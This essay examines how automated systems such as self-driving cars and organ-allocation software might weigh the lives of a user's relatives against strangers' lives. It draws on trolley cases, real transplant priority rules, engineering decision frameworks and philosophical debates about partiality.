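# Moral rules for automated choices between lives when one belongs to a relative

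## Choosing between lives when one belongs to a relative

Automated systems now steer cars and rank patients for transplants, and some of their decisions affect who lives. In a life-versus-life conflict, every option lets at least one person die, and the options differ in who dies. Philosophers have argued about such conflicts for decades, mostly in cases involving strangers. The question changes when one of the people at risk is a relative or partner of someone the system serves. A relation rule makes the choice depend on that relationship.

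Most of the discussion goes back to the trolley problem, which the English philosopher Philippa Foot described in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram must steer onto one of two narrow tracks, one with five men working on it and the other with one. In the best known of the many variants that later philosophers devised, the only way to stop the tram is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path, and most people who approve of steering toward the one man disapprove of the push. Foot's workmen are anonymous, but in an older version the one person on the line is the switchman's own child. Frank Chapman Sharp included that version in a moral questionnaire he gave to undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin in 1905.

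Two cases reintroduce family relationships. In Case A, a passenger's car must hit either her 70-year-old mother or her 20-year-old daughter. In Case B, it must hit either her brother or five strangers.

Both cases are hypothetical. They assume that the car has exactly two options, that each is certain to kill, and that the software can tell who is standing in the road and how that person is related to the woman in the car. Few of these things are certain in a real emergency. Automotive engineers often reply that the car should avoid the dilemma altogether, with a safe speed, enough distance and good brakes. The cases are still useful because one can vary the kinship and keep everything else fixed.

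When the choice is between one relative and one stranger, one person dies either way, so kinship could break the tie without adding a death. In Case B, sparing the brother means four more people die. Anyone who would have the car spare him must say how many strangers' deaths would be too many. The break-even number is the number of strangers whose lives together weigh as much as one relative's under a given rule. It is one for a rule that only counts lives and more than five for a rule that spares the brother in Case B.

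In Case A, a rule that favours family can't choose between the passenger's mother and her daughter, because both are family. Even a rule that counted genes would produce a tie, because relatedness (r), the expected share of genes that two people have in common by descent, is 0.5 between the passenger and each woman. The choice has to depend on something else, such as age or chance, and a person who thinks that kinship matters enormously may have no view on what that should be.

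### The moral terms

Partiality means giving more weight to some people because of one's relationship to them. Parents are the usual example. Most people expect a mother to take special care of her own child, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), they would find it bizarre or worse if she saw the child as just one among millions.

Impartiality, where lives are at stake, means giving the same weight to everyone's life, whoever is choosing. People ordinarily expect it mainly of those in certain roles, such as judges, umpires and representatives of public institutions. An umpire whose son is batting must apply the same rules to him as to any other player. The philosopher Bernard Gert offered a more exact definition, which the encyclopedia adopts as its starting point. He said that a person is impartial toward a group in some respect if her actions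 in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group gain or lose. On this definition, a person is impartial only toward a particular group and in a particular respect. A professor with five children can be impartial between them, partial to them over other people's children, and impartial between the candidates for a job. A car that always spared the younger person would be impartial about kinship in Case A but not about age.

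The encyclopedia, following Brad Hooker, notes that people can impartially apply a rule that requires partiality, such as "parents must look after their own children". Similarly, a law under which every car favoured its own passenger's family would treat all passengers alike. A key disagreement between defenders and opponents of relation rules is whether this equal treatment is enough, given that not everyone on the road is a passenger.

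An agent-relative reason holds for an agent because of who that agent is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* calls a reason agent-neutral if anyone else in a position to act would necessarily have it too, and agent-relative otherwise. Suppose Peter and Paul could each buy Mary a dinner she would enjoy. Her enjoyment gives both men a reason to do it. Peter is also her friend, which gives him a second reason that Paul lacks.

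A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular people because of a relationship, a promise or a role. If a woman has promised to remind her friend that he gave up alcohol for Lent, she owes him the reminder, but the other drinkers at the bar do not. Everyone at the bar, including her, would have a duty to warn him if his glass contained poison. Philosophers call that a natural duty, meaning one that everybody owes to everybody.

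### Whose relative

A machine has no relatives. Under the test for agent-relative reasons, the special reason to spare the brother in Case B belongs to the passenger. That reason would disappear if another woman were in the passenger seat, but no reason for sparing him would appear or disappear if another maker's software controlled the same car with the same two options. A relation rule for a machine therefore has to name a relation-holder, the human whose relatives are at stake, so the instruction "spare the brother" is incomplete unless it specifies whose brother.

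Changing the relation-holder can reverse the answer. If the passenger is the relation-holder, Case B is a choice between a brother and five strangers. If the relation-holder is instead a pedestrian on the pavement whose son is one of the five, the passenger's brother is a stranger and the group includes a relative, so kinship and numbers both favour the group. If there is no relation-holder, the choice is between one person and five, and kinship plays no part.

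Case A changes even more depending on whose relationships count. For the passenger, the choice is between her mother and her daughter. For the older woman in the road, it is between her own life and her granddaughter's, and she may well have a firm preference. If no one's relationships count, the car is choosing between a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old, and it has no basis for choosing unless the rule counts age.

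Family duty does not by itself show that the passenger should be the relation-holder, the person whose family ties count. She is the obvious candidate if she owns the car, but the owner may be at home, two passengers may have relatives on opposite sides of the road, and a taxi serves whoever paid the fare. Pedestrians also have families, but they have no say in the programming. Choosing a relation-holder is therefore a separate moral decision, and someone has to make it before anyone can argue about particular relatives, such as mothers and brothers.

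### Deciding, advising and predicting

Researchers have different goals when they build moral reasoning into machines. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists several, including deciding on the most ethical choice in a situation, advising people, and mimicking the way people decide. These goals are easily confused, and a rule about relatives means something different for each.

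An automated system makes the decision when a vehicle swerves on its own or when an allocation system's ranking determines which patient gets an organ. The people who wrote the rule made that choice in advance, for others they will never meet, and they are the ones who must justify it.

A chatbot that answers "whom should I save?" leaves the act to the person who asked. It is usually clear that the relative is that person's, so the chatbot can properly point out reasons that only she has. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes an early medical program with this division of labour, which derived general rules from training cases and then gave advice along with its reasoning. If a patient refused an antibiotic that could save his life, the program advised the nurse to try again to change his mind, and the nurse was free to ignore the advice. Its designers never tried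 it with real users, so it gives no evidence of how nurses respond to such advice. If a nurse follows every recommendation without reviewing it, the program is in effect making the decisions.

A system that predicts what people would say succeeds when it matches their answers. If a model forecasts that nine people in ten would spare the daughter in Case A, and nine in ten say so, the forecast is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the car ought to spare her. Zhong and colleagues draw the same distinction between normative ethics, which sets out how people should act, and descriptive ethics, which studies how they actually judge. Engineers can overlook this distinction when they fit a model to the public's answers, such as those the online platform Moral Machine collected, and connect the model to the steering. The prediction then determines what the car does, though nobody has argued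 that it should.

### Machine ethics and its dilemmas

Machine ethics is the part of AI ethics that tries to make machines themselves behave morally, as opposed to judging how people use them. Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in a 1987 magazine article. In 2005, researchers first met to discuss how to implement the idea, and Zhong and colleagues say most of the field's development has happened in the past fifteen years or so.

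Researchers in the field often classify machines using a scheme that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006. An ethical-impact agent has moral effects, as the robot camel jockeys of Qatar did when they replaced enslaved children. An implicit ethical agent has acceptable conduct built into it, as when a cash machine pays out the right sum without representing honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral principles and works out what they imply, much as a chess program represents the board and computes the legal moves. Full ethical agents have consciousness and free will, and human beings are the standard example. Zhong and colleagues confine their survey mainly to explicit agents because they judge that machines are still some way from being full ethical agents. On Moor's scheme, a car that only brakes hard and keeps to its lane would be an implicit agent, while one that represented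 who was whose brother and applied a principle about brothers would be an explicit agent.

Researchers began using dilemmas largely to test whether a moral rule programmed into a robot works. Nallur points out that such programming can be fragile. In one humanoid robot that followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, a single typo in the code could have reversed the robot's priorities. Simulated dilemmas cost less than careful physical experiments, and other laboratories can run the same ones.

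Nallur finds four dilemmas in common use, with the trolley problem the most popular. The others concern a robot that might sacrifice itself to save an object its owner values, an agent that has to choose between baking a cake and killing someone, and a care robot that might lie to get a patient to exercise. None of them puts a relative at risk. He grants that such cases are mostly extreme and unlikely to occur, and that their selection may reflect technologists' biases, but he expects engineers to keep using them because they have no other objective test. The lack of an alternative explains why dilemmas are popular, but it is a poor reason to trust a machine that passes, since a test needs a correct answer and there is no agreed one for Case B.

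### Kinship in systems already in use

No vehicle on the road is known to use kinship as an input. Proprietary software could conceal such a rule, but the rule would also need data about the passenger's family and a way to recognise a relative in the road, and there is no sign of either.

Organ allocation is different. At least three countries let kinship move a patient up the waiting list.

Since 2012, Israel has given patients waiting for a transplant extra points based on their own and their relatives' decisions about organ donation. *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, a 2020 article, describes the scale. A patient gets 3.5 points if he or a first-degree relative consented to the removal of organs from a dead family member, or gave an organ while alive. A patient who signed a donor card at least three years before joining the list gets 2 points, and one who never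 registered gets 1 point if a first-degree relative signed a card at least that early. Two unregistered patients with the same medical claim can therefore differ in rank because one patient's mother signed a card.

China allocates organs through a national computer system that weighs region, illness and compatibility, among other things, according to the National Health Commission's *Law, reform, love advance progress in China's organ donation, transplant* (2018). A priority for the immediate family of deceased donors first appeared in the country's allocation policy in late 2010 and came into effect in 2018, and a regulation in force since May 2024 confirmed it. Nashan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Legal Framework on Organ Donation and Transplantation in China*, report a priority tied to relatives "under equivalent conditions", which suggests a tie-breaker, but their wording leaves it unclear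 exactly who benefits. Wang directs the computer system and Huang chairs the national transplant committee, so this is an insiders' account. Writing independently, 唐, 苗 and 田 (2024) state more plainly in *器官捐献家庭优先激励的道德合理性与实际有效性* that the regulation gives the close relatives of organ donors priority in the ranking.

Under Article 6-2 of Japan's transplant law, a person who agrees in writing to donate organs after death may also ask in writing that relatives be given priority. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *親族への優先提供について* (2009) records what the bill's sponsors told parliament. Kono Taro said that guidelines would limit the priority to parents, children and spouses who had already registered as recipients. Yamauchi Koichi said that, as he understood it, a computer ranked patients automatically on medical data alone, and that medical suitability would still count after the change.

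A working group then had to decide how the donor's wish should affect the ranking. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *親族優先提供と移植希望者（レシピエント）選択基準の関係について* (2009) contains the group's October 2009 proposal to put a medically suitable relative first on the list. One opinion in the group was that the law placed such a relative ahead of patients in more urgent need. Members also feared that the rule might drive people to suicide to give a relative an organ, especially a heart, which no living donor can give. The criteria Japan finally adopted may differ from this proposal.

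In all three countries, the person whose relative gets priority is a donor or registered donor, whereas in Case B that person is a passenger. Israel and China give priority as a reward to encourage families to donate, so a patient benefits from what a relative did or promised. Japan's priority is closer to plain partiality, because it carries out a dying person's wish to favour a child or spouse over strangers. An organ given to one patient is unavailable to others, and some patients further down the list die waiting.

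## Forms a rule about relatives can take in a machine

The designer of a car could write a rule about relatives in at least four forms. A strict ranking always puts relatives first, as Japan's working group proposed for organs. A tie-breaker counts kinship only when the options are otherwise equal, as China's wording suggests. A multiplier gives relatives extra weight that other considerations can outweigh, much as Israel's points do. A competing-claims rule starts from what each person on the road can demand of the vehicle.

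### Ranking, breaking ties and multiplying

Engineers already have a notation that can express the first three forms. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the company nuTonomy used to specify the behaviour of its self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, where zero means full compliance and a higher score means a worse violation. The designer then orders the rules by priority. No outcome counts as infeasible, so the car picks the least bad option even when every option is terrible.

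Their driving examples concern obstacles and lane markings, but two rules are enough to account for relatives. Let D be the number of people who die and K the number of the relation-holder's relatives who die. In Case B, hitting the brother gives D = 1 and K = 1, while hitting the strangers gives D = 5 and K = 0. In Case A, both options give D = 1 and K = 1.

Under a strict ranking, the software compares the options on K first and uses D only to break ties. In Case B the car spares the brother, and it would still spare him if there were five hundred strangers, so this rule has no break-even number. In Case A the options tie on both scores, so the rule does not decide between them.

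Rankings of this kind can produce drastic results when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the ranking uses the expected number of relatives killed, since a real car deals in probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the brother then outranks the certain death of five strangers. The designer can set the software to ignore risks to relatives below some threshold, but any risk just above it still outranks everything else.

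A tie-breaker reverses the order and puts K below D. One attraction for a cautious designer is that a new rule at the bottom of a rulebook never overturns a preference that the older rules had settled, as Censi and colleagues show. In Case B the car hits the brother. It would spare him if the alternative were hitting a single stranger, so the break-even number is one, with the tie going to the relative. This ordering again gives no answer in Case A.

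A kinship tie-breaker might almost never apply. The harm rule that Censi and colleagues suggest for unavoidable collisions measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, and two collisions will hardly ever transfer exactly the same amount. Kinship would affect the choice only if the designer rounded the scores into bands. A tie-breaker is supposed to allow no extra harm to strangers for a relative's sake, but this one would allow as much as the width of a band.

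A multiplier merges the two rules into one score, D + (m − 1)K, so that each relative counts as m strangers. Rulebooks allow this too, because the designer may combine two rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. Hitting the brother scores m and hitting the five strangers scores 5. The car therefore hits the brother at m = 4 and spares him at m = 6. The options tie at m = 5, so m is the break-even number. In Case A both options score m, whatever m is. A multiplier just above one acts like a tie-breaker in small emergencies but can choose differently in large ones. At m = 1.1, twenty relatives count as 22 strangers, so the car spares them over twenty-one strangers, whom a tie-breaker would save.

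A designer might also write both rules without deciding how they relate. The two outcomes in Case B would then be incomparable. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as useful because they leave the software free to settle details nobody cares about, and they expect developers to close the gaps that matter. They think national regulation based on public debate should ideally set the priorities. Until someone set them, the choice between a brother and five strangers would depend on some arbitrary detail of the planning software.

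### Letting the passenger set the weight

A maker could let the passenger set m instead of fixing it at the factory. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a dial with three settings. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its own passengers to save other people, in egoistic mode it always sacrifices other people to save its passengers, and in impartial mode it gives every life the same importance and minimises deaths. They add that the dial could cover "kin altruism", so that an egoistic car would also always save the passenger's family or significant others. With that addition, egoistic mode is a strict ranking and the passenger is the relation-holder.

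Without it, the dial makes no difference in Cases A and B, because the passenger is in no danger. Contissa and colleagues hold that the car should then minimise the number of deaths, which in Case B means hitting the brother.

They also describe a continuous version of the dial, whose position, x, sets the weight of the passenger's life. A third party's life has weight 1 − x, so at x = 0.6 the passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much. For each option, the software multiplies the weight by the probability of death and the number of people at risk, then chooses the option with the lower total. In their example, swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger and driving on has a 0.9 chance of killing a third party. The totals are 0.30 and 0.36, so the car swerves. If driving on had a 0.7 chance of killing the third party, its total would be 0.28 and the car would drive on, even though that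 is more likely to kill someone than swerving.

If x is the weight of a relative's life, the dial is equivalent to a multiplier of m = x/(1 − x). A break-even number of 4 corresponds to x = 0.8. In Case B, the totals at that setting are 0.8 for the brother and 1.0 for the strangers, so the car hits the brother. It starts to spare him at about 0.83. Small movements near the top of the dial have large effects, since 0.95 corresponds to 19 strangers and 0.99 to 99. A passenger who moved it from 0.95 to 0.99 might not realize that she had asked for about five times as much protection.

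Contissa and colleagues have a legal reason for giving the choice to the passenger. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms others to escape grave danger, but it is controversial whether this defence of necessity covers someone who is not in danger himself and is not protecting his kin. A programmer who decides in advance to save other people's relatives is such a person. A passenger who sets the dial for her own family may have a stronger defence, though Contissa and colleagues mostly analyse threats to the passenger's own life.

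The main objection to individual settings is that they shift risk onto everybody else. According to Contissa and colleagues, Gogoll and Müller argued in 2016 that personal settings would lead to socially unwanted outcomes, and that a mandatory setting that minimises risk is in society's considered interest. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things*, a 2019 review, describes the same worry that society may end up worse off if each person chooses selfishly than if everyone had to minimise harm.

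Suppose emergencies like Case B happen regularly, and anyone caught in one is equally likely to be in any of the six places in the road. If every car saves the greater number, that person has a one-in-six chance of dying. If every car spares its own passenger's relative, the chance is five in six. Each family gains some protection from its own car but loses much more because other people's cars follow the same rule.

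Contissa and colleagues reply that a compulsory impartial setting may put people off automated cars, and that society would then lose whatever safety advantage those cars have over human drivers. They would make selfish passengers pay higher insurance premiums. A passenger might also owe compensation, even where the necessity defence rules out punishment. They also want regulators or courts to limit how selfish a setting may be. In their extreme example, a passenger values her life at 99 times a stranger's, so her car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than swerve and expose her to a 2% risk of death. A manufacturer whose dial allowed illegal settings would be liable along with the user.

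The financial part of this reply is weak because premiums reduce the danger only if they persuade people to turn the dial down, and a rich passenger may pay instead. A legal limit does reduce the danger, but it is a mandatory setting for anyone who wanted to go further, which is a good part of what Gogoll and Müller were asking for.

### Competing claims

The Ethical Valence Theory begins with individuals, whereas the rules so far compare totals. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) developed the theory in France and present it in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. In a footnote, they call it a "what if" study, meant to help legislators and regulators see what would follow if cars decided this way.

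Ordinary planning software drives the car until every available action would endanger a passenger or someone else, or break a traffic rule. A separate procedure then takes over. Every road user, inside the car or out, has a claim on the vehicle's behaviour simply by being there, and the worse the injury that person would suffer, the stronger the claim.

The software estimates harm to a person as c × |v_f − v_i|, where v_i and v_f are the person's velocities before and after the impact and c reflects how vulnerable that kind of road user is. For a pedestrian, the model assumes that the car does not slow down and that the pedestrian ends up moving at the car's speed. Because a manoeuvre can go wrong, the software averages the harm over the likely results. In the worked example, a steering command normally succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the car onto a neighbouring path. Harm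 counts as severe when the change in velocity exceeds 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h) for a pedestrian, or 7.78 metres per second for the occupants of a car in a frontal crash.

Each person also has a valence, which represents how acceptable society finds it to satisfy that person's claim. Evans and colleagues compare the claim to a voice and the valence to its volume. Their sample table lists six classes in order: young pedestrians, pedestrians over 65, young vehicle passengers, vehicle passengers over 65, adult pedestrians and adult vehicle passengers.

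The car then uses a moral profile to settle conflicts between its passengers and everyone else. Under "risk-averse altruism", it protects the road user with the highest valence unless the risk to its passengers is severe. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe.

Evans and colleagues test both profiles on a car that must hit another vehicle, a child pedestrian or a wall. At 15 metres per second, every option exceeds the severity limit. The altruist car then falls back on protecting its occupants and hits the child, while the egoist car hits the wall. At half that speed, hitting the child or the wall stays below the limits, so the altruist car hits the wall and the egoist car hits the child. A buyer who chose a profile by its name could easily choose the wrong one.

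In Case A, much depends on the table, which puts the 70-year-old mother in the second class and the 20-year-old daughter in the fifth. The passenger is in no danger, so the altruist profile, as defined, protects the mother, and the car hits the daughter. In the worked example, however, the software treats an option as severe once the pedestrian's own change of speed passes the limit, and then minimises harm to the car's occupants. That harm is zero whichever woman the car hits, so this procedure would not choose between the two women.

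In Case B, if all six people are adults on foot, they are in the same class. Evans and colleagues favor the group with more members in a high class, so the car hits the brother. If he were 66, he would move up to the second class and probably outrank five younger adults. Counting people within a class also fits poorly with the theory's foundations, since Evans and colleagues say the theory does not add claims together.

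Kinship plays no part in any of these results, and none of the tables or formulas includes it. The published classes use only age and whether the person is on foot or in a vehicle. However, Evans and colleagues think a passenger probably expects her car to be partial to her and her family, and they allow valences to cover some partiality between the car and its passengers.

Adding kinship would split each class into relatives and non-relatives, turning six classes into twelve, and someone would have to decide, for instance, whether an adult brother outranks a child whom the passenger has never met. At present a pedestrian has the same valence for every car with the same table. With kinship included, the valence would also depend on the passenger, so the same man would rank high for his sister's car and low for the one behind it. There is also a legal obstacle, because Germany's ethics commission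 on automated driving rejected any distinction based on personal features. As Evans and colleagues read it, this seems to leave little beyond types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians. That would already rule out their own age classes.

A later version, in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), makes relatives easier to include by turning the valence into a numerical weight. One of its decision rules multiplies each person's expected harm by that weight, adds up the results and picks the action with the lowest sum. If relatives have weight m and everyone else has weight 1, this is the same as the multiplier rule, and with m = 4 the car saves the five strangers.

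Another of their rules, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the largest weighted harm to any one person. This rule never adds the strangers' harms together, so with the same weight of 4, the largest harm from hitting the brother is four times the largest harm from hitting the strangers. The car spares the brother, however many strangers it would hit instead. The effect of a weight therefore depends on how the designer chooses to combine the harms. Evans and colleagues suggest calibrating the weights on standard cases with agreed answers, but Case B has no agreed answer.

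In the 2023 version, the weights also apply in normal traffic. They scale the penalty for driving close to someone, so the car slows down near people with stronger claims or keeps further away from them. If kinship raised the weight, a car would give a brother at the kerb more room than a stranger. This difference in routine driving might affect more people than the rare crashes in which someone has to die.

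### Counting the grief of survivors

*A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework called Augmented Utilitarianism. In the framework's simplest form, the car scores each possible state of the world as a weighted sum of attributes such as physical harm, psychological harm, legality and damage to the car. Gros and colleagues adapted biomedical ethics to cars to draw up a first list of attributes. A governing body appoints people, called experiencers, to represent society's values. They then rank the attributes and propose missing ones, so the list can change as those values do.

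To test the method, Gros and colleagues asked 100 people aged 18 to 34, recruited on campus, to rate how relevant each attribute was in a series of traffic scenarios. In life-or-death scenarios, physical harm scored 4.61 out of 5, psychological harm 3.69 and social status 1.86. A lottery scored 2.39, although it is the obvious way to settle a case like Case A when nothing else separates the options.

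The framework considers the victim's family. One participant explained that killing a man with a family would cause more people psychological damage than killing a man without one. On this approach, the passenger's grief for her brother counts in Case B, and so does the grief of the five strangers' families. The framework does not need to specify a relation-holder, because every mourner's grief counts. Unless the brother is unusually loved or the strangers are unusually alone, grief is a further reason to save the five. In Case A, the same woman grieves either way, and the answer depends partly on whether she would suffer more from losing her mother or her daughter.

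Kinship to the passenger could enter the sum as one more attribute. Participants could propose attributes, and Gros and colleagues added two, environmental harm and energy efficiency. The absence of kinship from these additions is weak evidence that people think it irrelevant, because the car was empty in the scenario the paper quotes at length. The study measured how relevant people found each attribute, but not how much of one they would trade for another, so it gives no break-even number and a designer could not yet use it to compute an answer to either case.

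### Recognising a relative

To apply any relation rule, a car needs data on who in the road is related to whom. Evans and colleagues intend valences to track visible features that the car's object-recognition software can pick out, such as height, age or a cyclist's helmet, but kinship is not visible. The other sources they list, passenger input and signals between the car and other vehicles or devices, are more promising. A passenger might register her brother's face or his phone, but his face may be turned away, and he may have lent his phone to a friend. Pedestrians would also have an incentive to register as family with as many car owners as they could.

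The car would therefore usually have only a probability, p, that the man in the road is her brother. A multiplier of m then gives him an expected weight of 1 + p(m − 1). The table shows how high p must be before the software spares him instead of five strangers, assuming none of the five could be a relative.

| Form of rule | Probability needed to spare the man in Case B |
|---|---|
| Strict ranking | Anything above zero |
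| Tie-breaker | It never spares him |
| Multiplier, m = 4 | It never spares him |
| Multiplier, m = 6 | Above 0.80 |
| Multiplier, m = 10 | Above 0.44 |
| Competing claims, with relatives in a higher class | Whatever certainty the designer requires before the software labels someone a relative |

A strict ranking is the most dangerous form of the rule when the data are poor. A slight resemblance to the passenger's brother would be enough to make the car kill five people to spare a man who might be a stranger. Under a tie-breaker, the same mistake causes no additional deaths, because it can only change which of two equally large groups the car hits. If the car instead fails to recognise a real brother, a strict ranking or a multiplier falls back on counting lives.

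### Two passengers with different relatives

Suppose Anna and Ben share a car that must hit either Anna's brother or a group made up of Ben's sister and four strangers. Under a strict ranking that puts relatives first and pools both families, each side has one relative, so the number of deaths decides and the car hits Anna's brother. Anna might reasonably complain that the same rule would have saved him if she had been riding alone. If the designer instead writes a separate rule for each passenger, one family has to rank above the other, and kinship gives no basis for choosing which. A rule that uses kinship only to break ties avoids the conflict here because the numbers differ, but it can't settle a case with one relative on each side and no strangers.

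If each passenger sets their own dial, the more partial passenger has an advantage. Suppose Anna sets hers to count a relative as ten strangers and Ben sets his to two. Her brother then weighs 10, while Ben's sister and the four strangers with her weigh 6, so the car spares the brother, and Ben's sister dies because Ben chose a lower setting. The car could average the two settings and count each relative as six strangers, which would save the group, but then each passenger would gain by exaggerating.

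The Ethical Valence Theory has no procedure for this disagreement, because its profiles weigh the people inside the car, as one party, against those outside. If both relatives belonged to the same class, the decision would depend on the people beside them and the severity of the injuries.

A second passenger can change whom the car saves, even when the two passengers agree. In Case B with m = 4, the passenger's brother counts as four strangers, so the car saves the five strangers. If the passenger's sister is also in the car, the man in the road is a brother to both women. Software that adds a bonus of three for each passenger he is related to would then count him as seven strangers, and the car would kill the five. To prevent this, the designer has to specify that the bonus applies only once, however many of his relatives are in the car.

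## Arguments for letting a machine favour its user's relatives

The most common argument for letting a machine favour its user's relatives is that a woman may put her brother ahead of strangers, so a machine that acts for her may do the same. Philosophers have disputed for more than two centuries whether she may put him first, and extending that permission to a machine raises further problems.

### Godwin's fire

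The English philosopher William Godwin attacked family preference in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). He imagined a rescuer who can save only one of two people from a burning palace. One is Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write a book that will benefit thousands of readers, and the other is his chambermaid, who is the rescuer's mother. Godwin concluded that the rescuer must save Fénelon, and asked what magic there was in the pronoun "my" that could overturn this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) describes his reasoning as consequentialist, meaning that an act's results decide whether it is right. In a later edition, the servant is a valet who is the rescuer's father or brother, but Godwin's conclusion is the same.

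Godwin thought some people were worth more than others, so he was not impartial in the sense of giving every life the same weight. In Case B he would normally save the five strangers, but would save the brother if the brother's work promised enough good to the world.

Godwin also rejected gratitude as a reason to favour one's parents. He argued that two men who each prefer their own benefactor can't both be right, because neither benefactor can be both better and worse than the other. The argument works only if preferring someone means judging him to be the better man, and defenders of partiality deny that it does. They think the reasons are agent-relative, so each man has a reason to favour his own father without believing anything false about who is worth more. A daughter can save her mother from the fire while agreeing that the world needed the archbishop's book.

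### One thought too many

In 1970 the philosopher Charles Fried argued that nobody's interests should get priority because of who that person is. He then considered a man who can save one of two people in equal danger, at no risk to himself, when one of them is his wife. Fried's principle seemed to require the man to treat them equally, perhaps by tossing a coin, but Fried admitted that it would be absurd to insist on this.

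Bernard Williams replied that the husband needed no such defence, because the fact that she is his wife is reason enough. If he also has to reflect that morality permits men to save their wives in such situations, he has "one thought too many", which might disappoint his wife. Smyth (2018), in *Integration and Authority*, thinks that Williams overstated his case. A moral theory can approve of the rescue without requiring the husband to consult it while his wife drowns. Williams also could not object to every theory that justifies the husband, since his own theory of reasons did so. Smyth keeps a narrower demand, that the justification should fit into the life of someone who loves his wife, and argues that Kantian ethics has not met it.

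Little of this applies to a car. Williams was defending the husband's character, and software has no personal loyalties. Williams also wanted to spare the husband from considering whether he was permitted to save his wife, but somebody has to settle that question for a car when writing its general rule, long before any emergency. His argument explains why a sister need not seek permission before she grabs her brother's hand, but it gives an engineer no reason to program the preference. Fried's case also sets one life against one, so it offers no guidance on the four extra deaths in Case B.

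### Where the reasons come from

If family ties give people reasons to favour their relatives, a designer needs to know where those reasons come from, because that determines which relationships the software should look for.

Samuel Scheffler bases the case for partiality on the relationship itself. In *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, he argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly consists in treating the other person's needs as reasons to act that one would not otherwise have. On this view, a sister who gave her brother's danger no more weight than a stranger's would not value the relationship. In his lecture *Families, Nations and Strangers* (1994), he says that common sense treats special obligations as often much greater than the duties people owe to everyone.

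Niko Kolodny also starts from relationships and tries to explain why only some of them justify partiality. He counts feelings as well as actions, so partiality to a brother includes relief when he is safe and grief when he is not. Roughly, he thinks a long shared history takes on the significance of the encounters that make it up. If one kindness from a stranger calls for a little gratitude, years of kindness from the same person call for a great deal. One critic objects that Kolodny does not explain why single encounters are the right place to start, or why a long relationship is more than the sum of them.

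Simon Keller holds that the reasons for partiality come from the person loved. Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* compares his view with two rivals, using a case in which you have time to reach only one of two burning houses. One contains two strangers and the other contains your parents, Mike and Jean. Someone who traces partiality to a person's own projects would save the parents because they are "MY parents", and someone who traces it to relationships would save them because they are "my PARENTS". Keller would save them because they are Mike and Jean. In his view, the strangers may be just as valuable, but your relationship with Mike and Jean lets you see the value in them. Your partiality is also a special good for them that other people can't provide.

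None of these accounts depends on genes. A database of blood relatives would include a half-brother the passenger has never met, whom she may have no special reason to favour, but omit the stepfather who raised her. Keller's account creates a further difficulty, because the special good is being cared for by someone who loves you. A brother might get none of that good from software that treats every passenger's brother alike, though he would get a little more from a setting his sister had chosen for his sake.

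### Partiality that serves everyone

Impartialists don't have to condemn parents who feed their own children first. Even Godwin saw some truth in the argument that, as society then worked, people should provide for their own families before strangers, so that everyone had somebody to turn to. He accepted it only for ordinary cases and thought it did not apply in urgent ones.

On this view, favouring relatives is acceptable only where the general practice benefits everybody. Parents usually know what their children need and are nearby to provide it, so having parents look after their own children works fairly well. These advantages are absent in Case B, where the car has no better information about the brother's needs than about the strangers', and can avoid them as easily as him.

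Kantians also permit favouring relatives, but for a different reason. Smyth reports Marcia Baron's argument that a person can consistently want everyone to give special care to their loved ones in dire situations. A person can also consistently want everyone to stay impartial in them, so the husband who tosses a coin breaks no Kantian rule either. Smyth concludes that a Kantian can have only an indirect duty to save a spouse, because loving relationships help people carry out their other duties. An engineer who accepted all this might be free to write a relation rule, but would not be obliged to.

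A relation rule lets everyone favour their own family, but Hugh LaFollette points out in *Morality and Personal Relationships* that this is not enough to justify it. A racist's principle that white people should come first is also general, since it names no individual. Defenders of the rule therefore have to show that kinship, unlike race, is a good reason for treating people differently.

Scheffler answers that some relationships are valuable in themselves and create responsibilities that need no further source. *Is there a genuine tension between cosmopolitan egalitarianism and special responsibilities?* (2008) accepts that some relationships are valuable in themselves but denies that any are valuable unconditionally. On that view, a sister's bond with her brother can matter a great deal without entitling her to have five people run over.

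### Permission and duty

People who agree that partiality is sometimes right may still disagree about whether it is optional. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange distinguishes permissions to do less than the impartial best from duties to favour the people one is close to. A permission might let someone give a friend two units of happiness when she could have given a stranger five, though she would do nothing wrong by helping the stranger. If she had a duty to her friend, helping the stranger would wrong the friend. Lange thinks most people believe in both, while Shelly Kagan, the best-known critic, argues that neither common sense nor philosophy can justify the permissions.

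Whether the passenger has a permission or a duty to favour a relative affects what a designer could build. A person can decline to use a permission. A strict ranking fixed at the factory would take that choice away from a passenger who would rather save the five strangers, so a permission supports an optional setting at most. A duty would support more, because if the passenger owes it to her brother to save him, a car with no rule about relatives makes her fail him. But the duty would be hers, and the manufacturer owes her brother only what it owes everyone.

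Lange adds that duties to family are stronger than duties to strangers in several ways. A parent may have to risk her life to rescue her child from a river when she would not have to do so for a stranger. If a sister and a stranger both need help, the sister may come first even when her need is less urgent. Most importantly for Case B, it may sometimes be permissible to harm a stranger for the sake of a sister or child when it would be wrong to do so for another stranger.

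### Saving and killing

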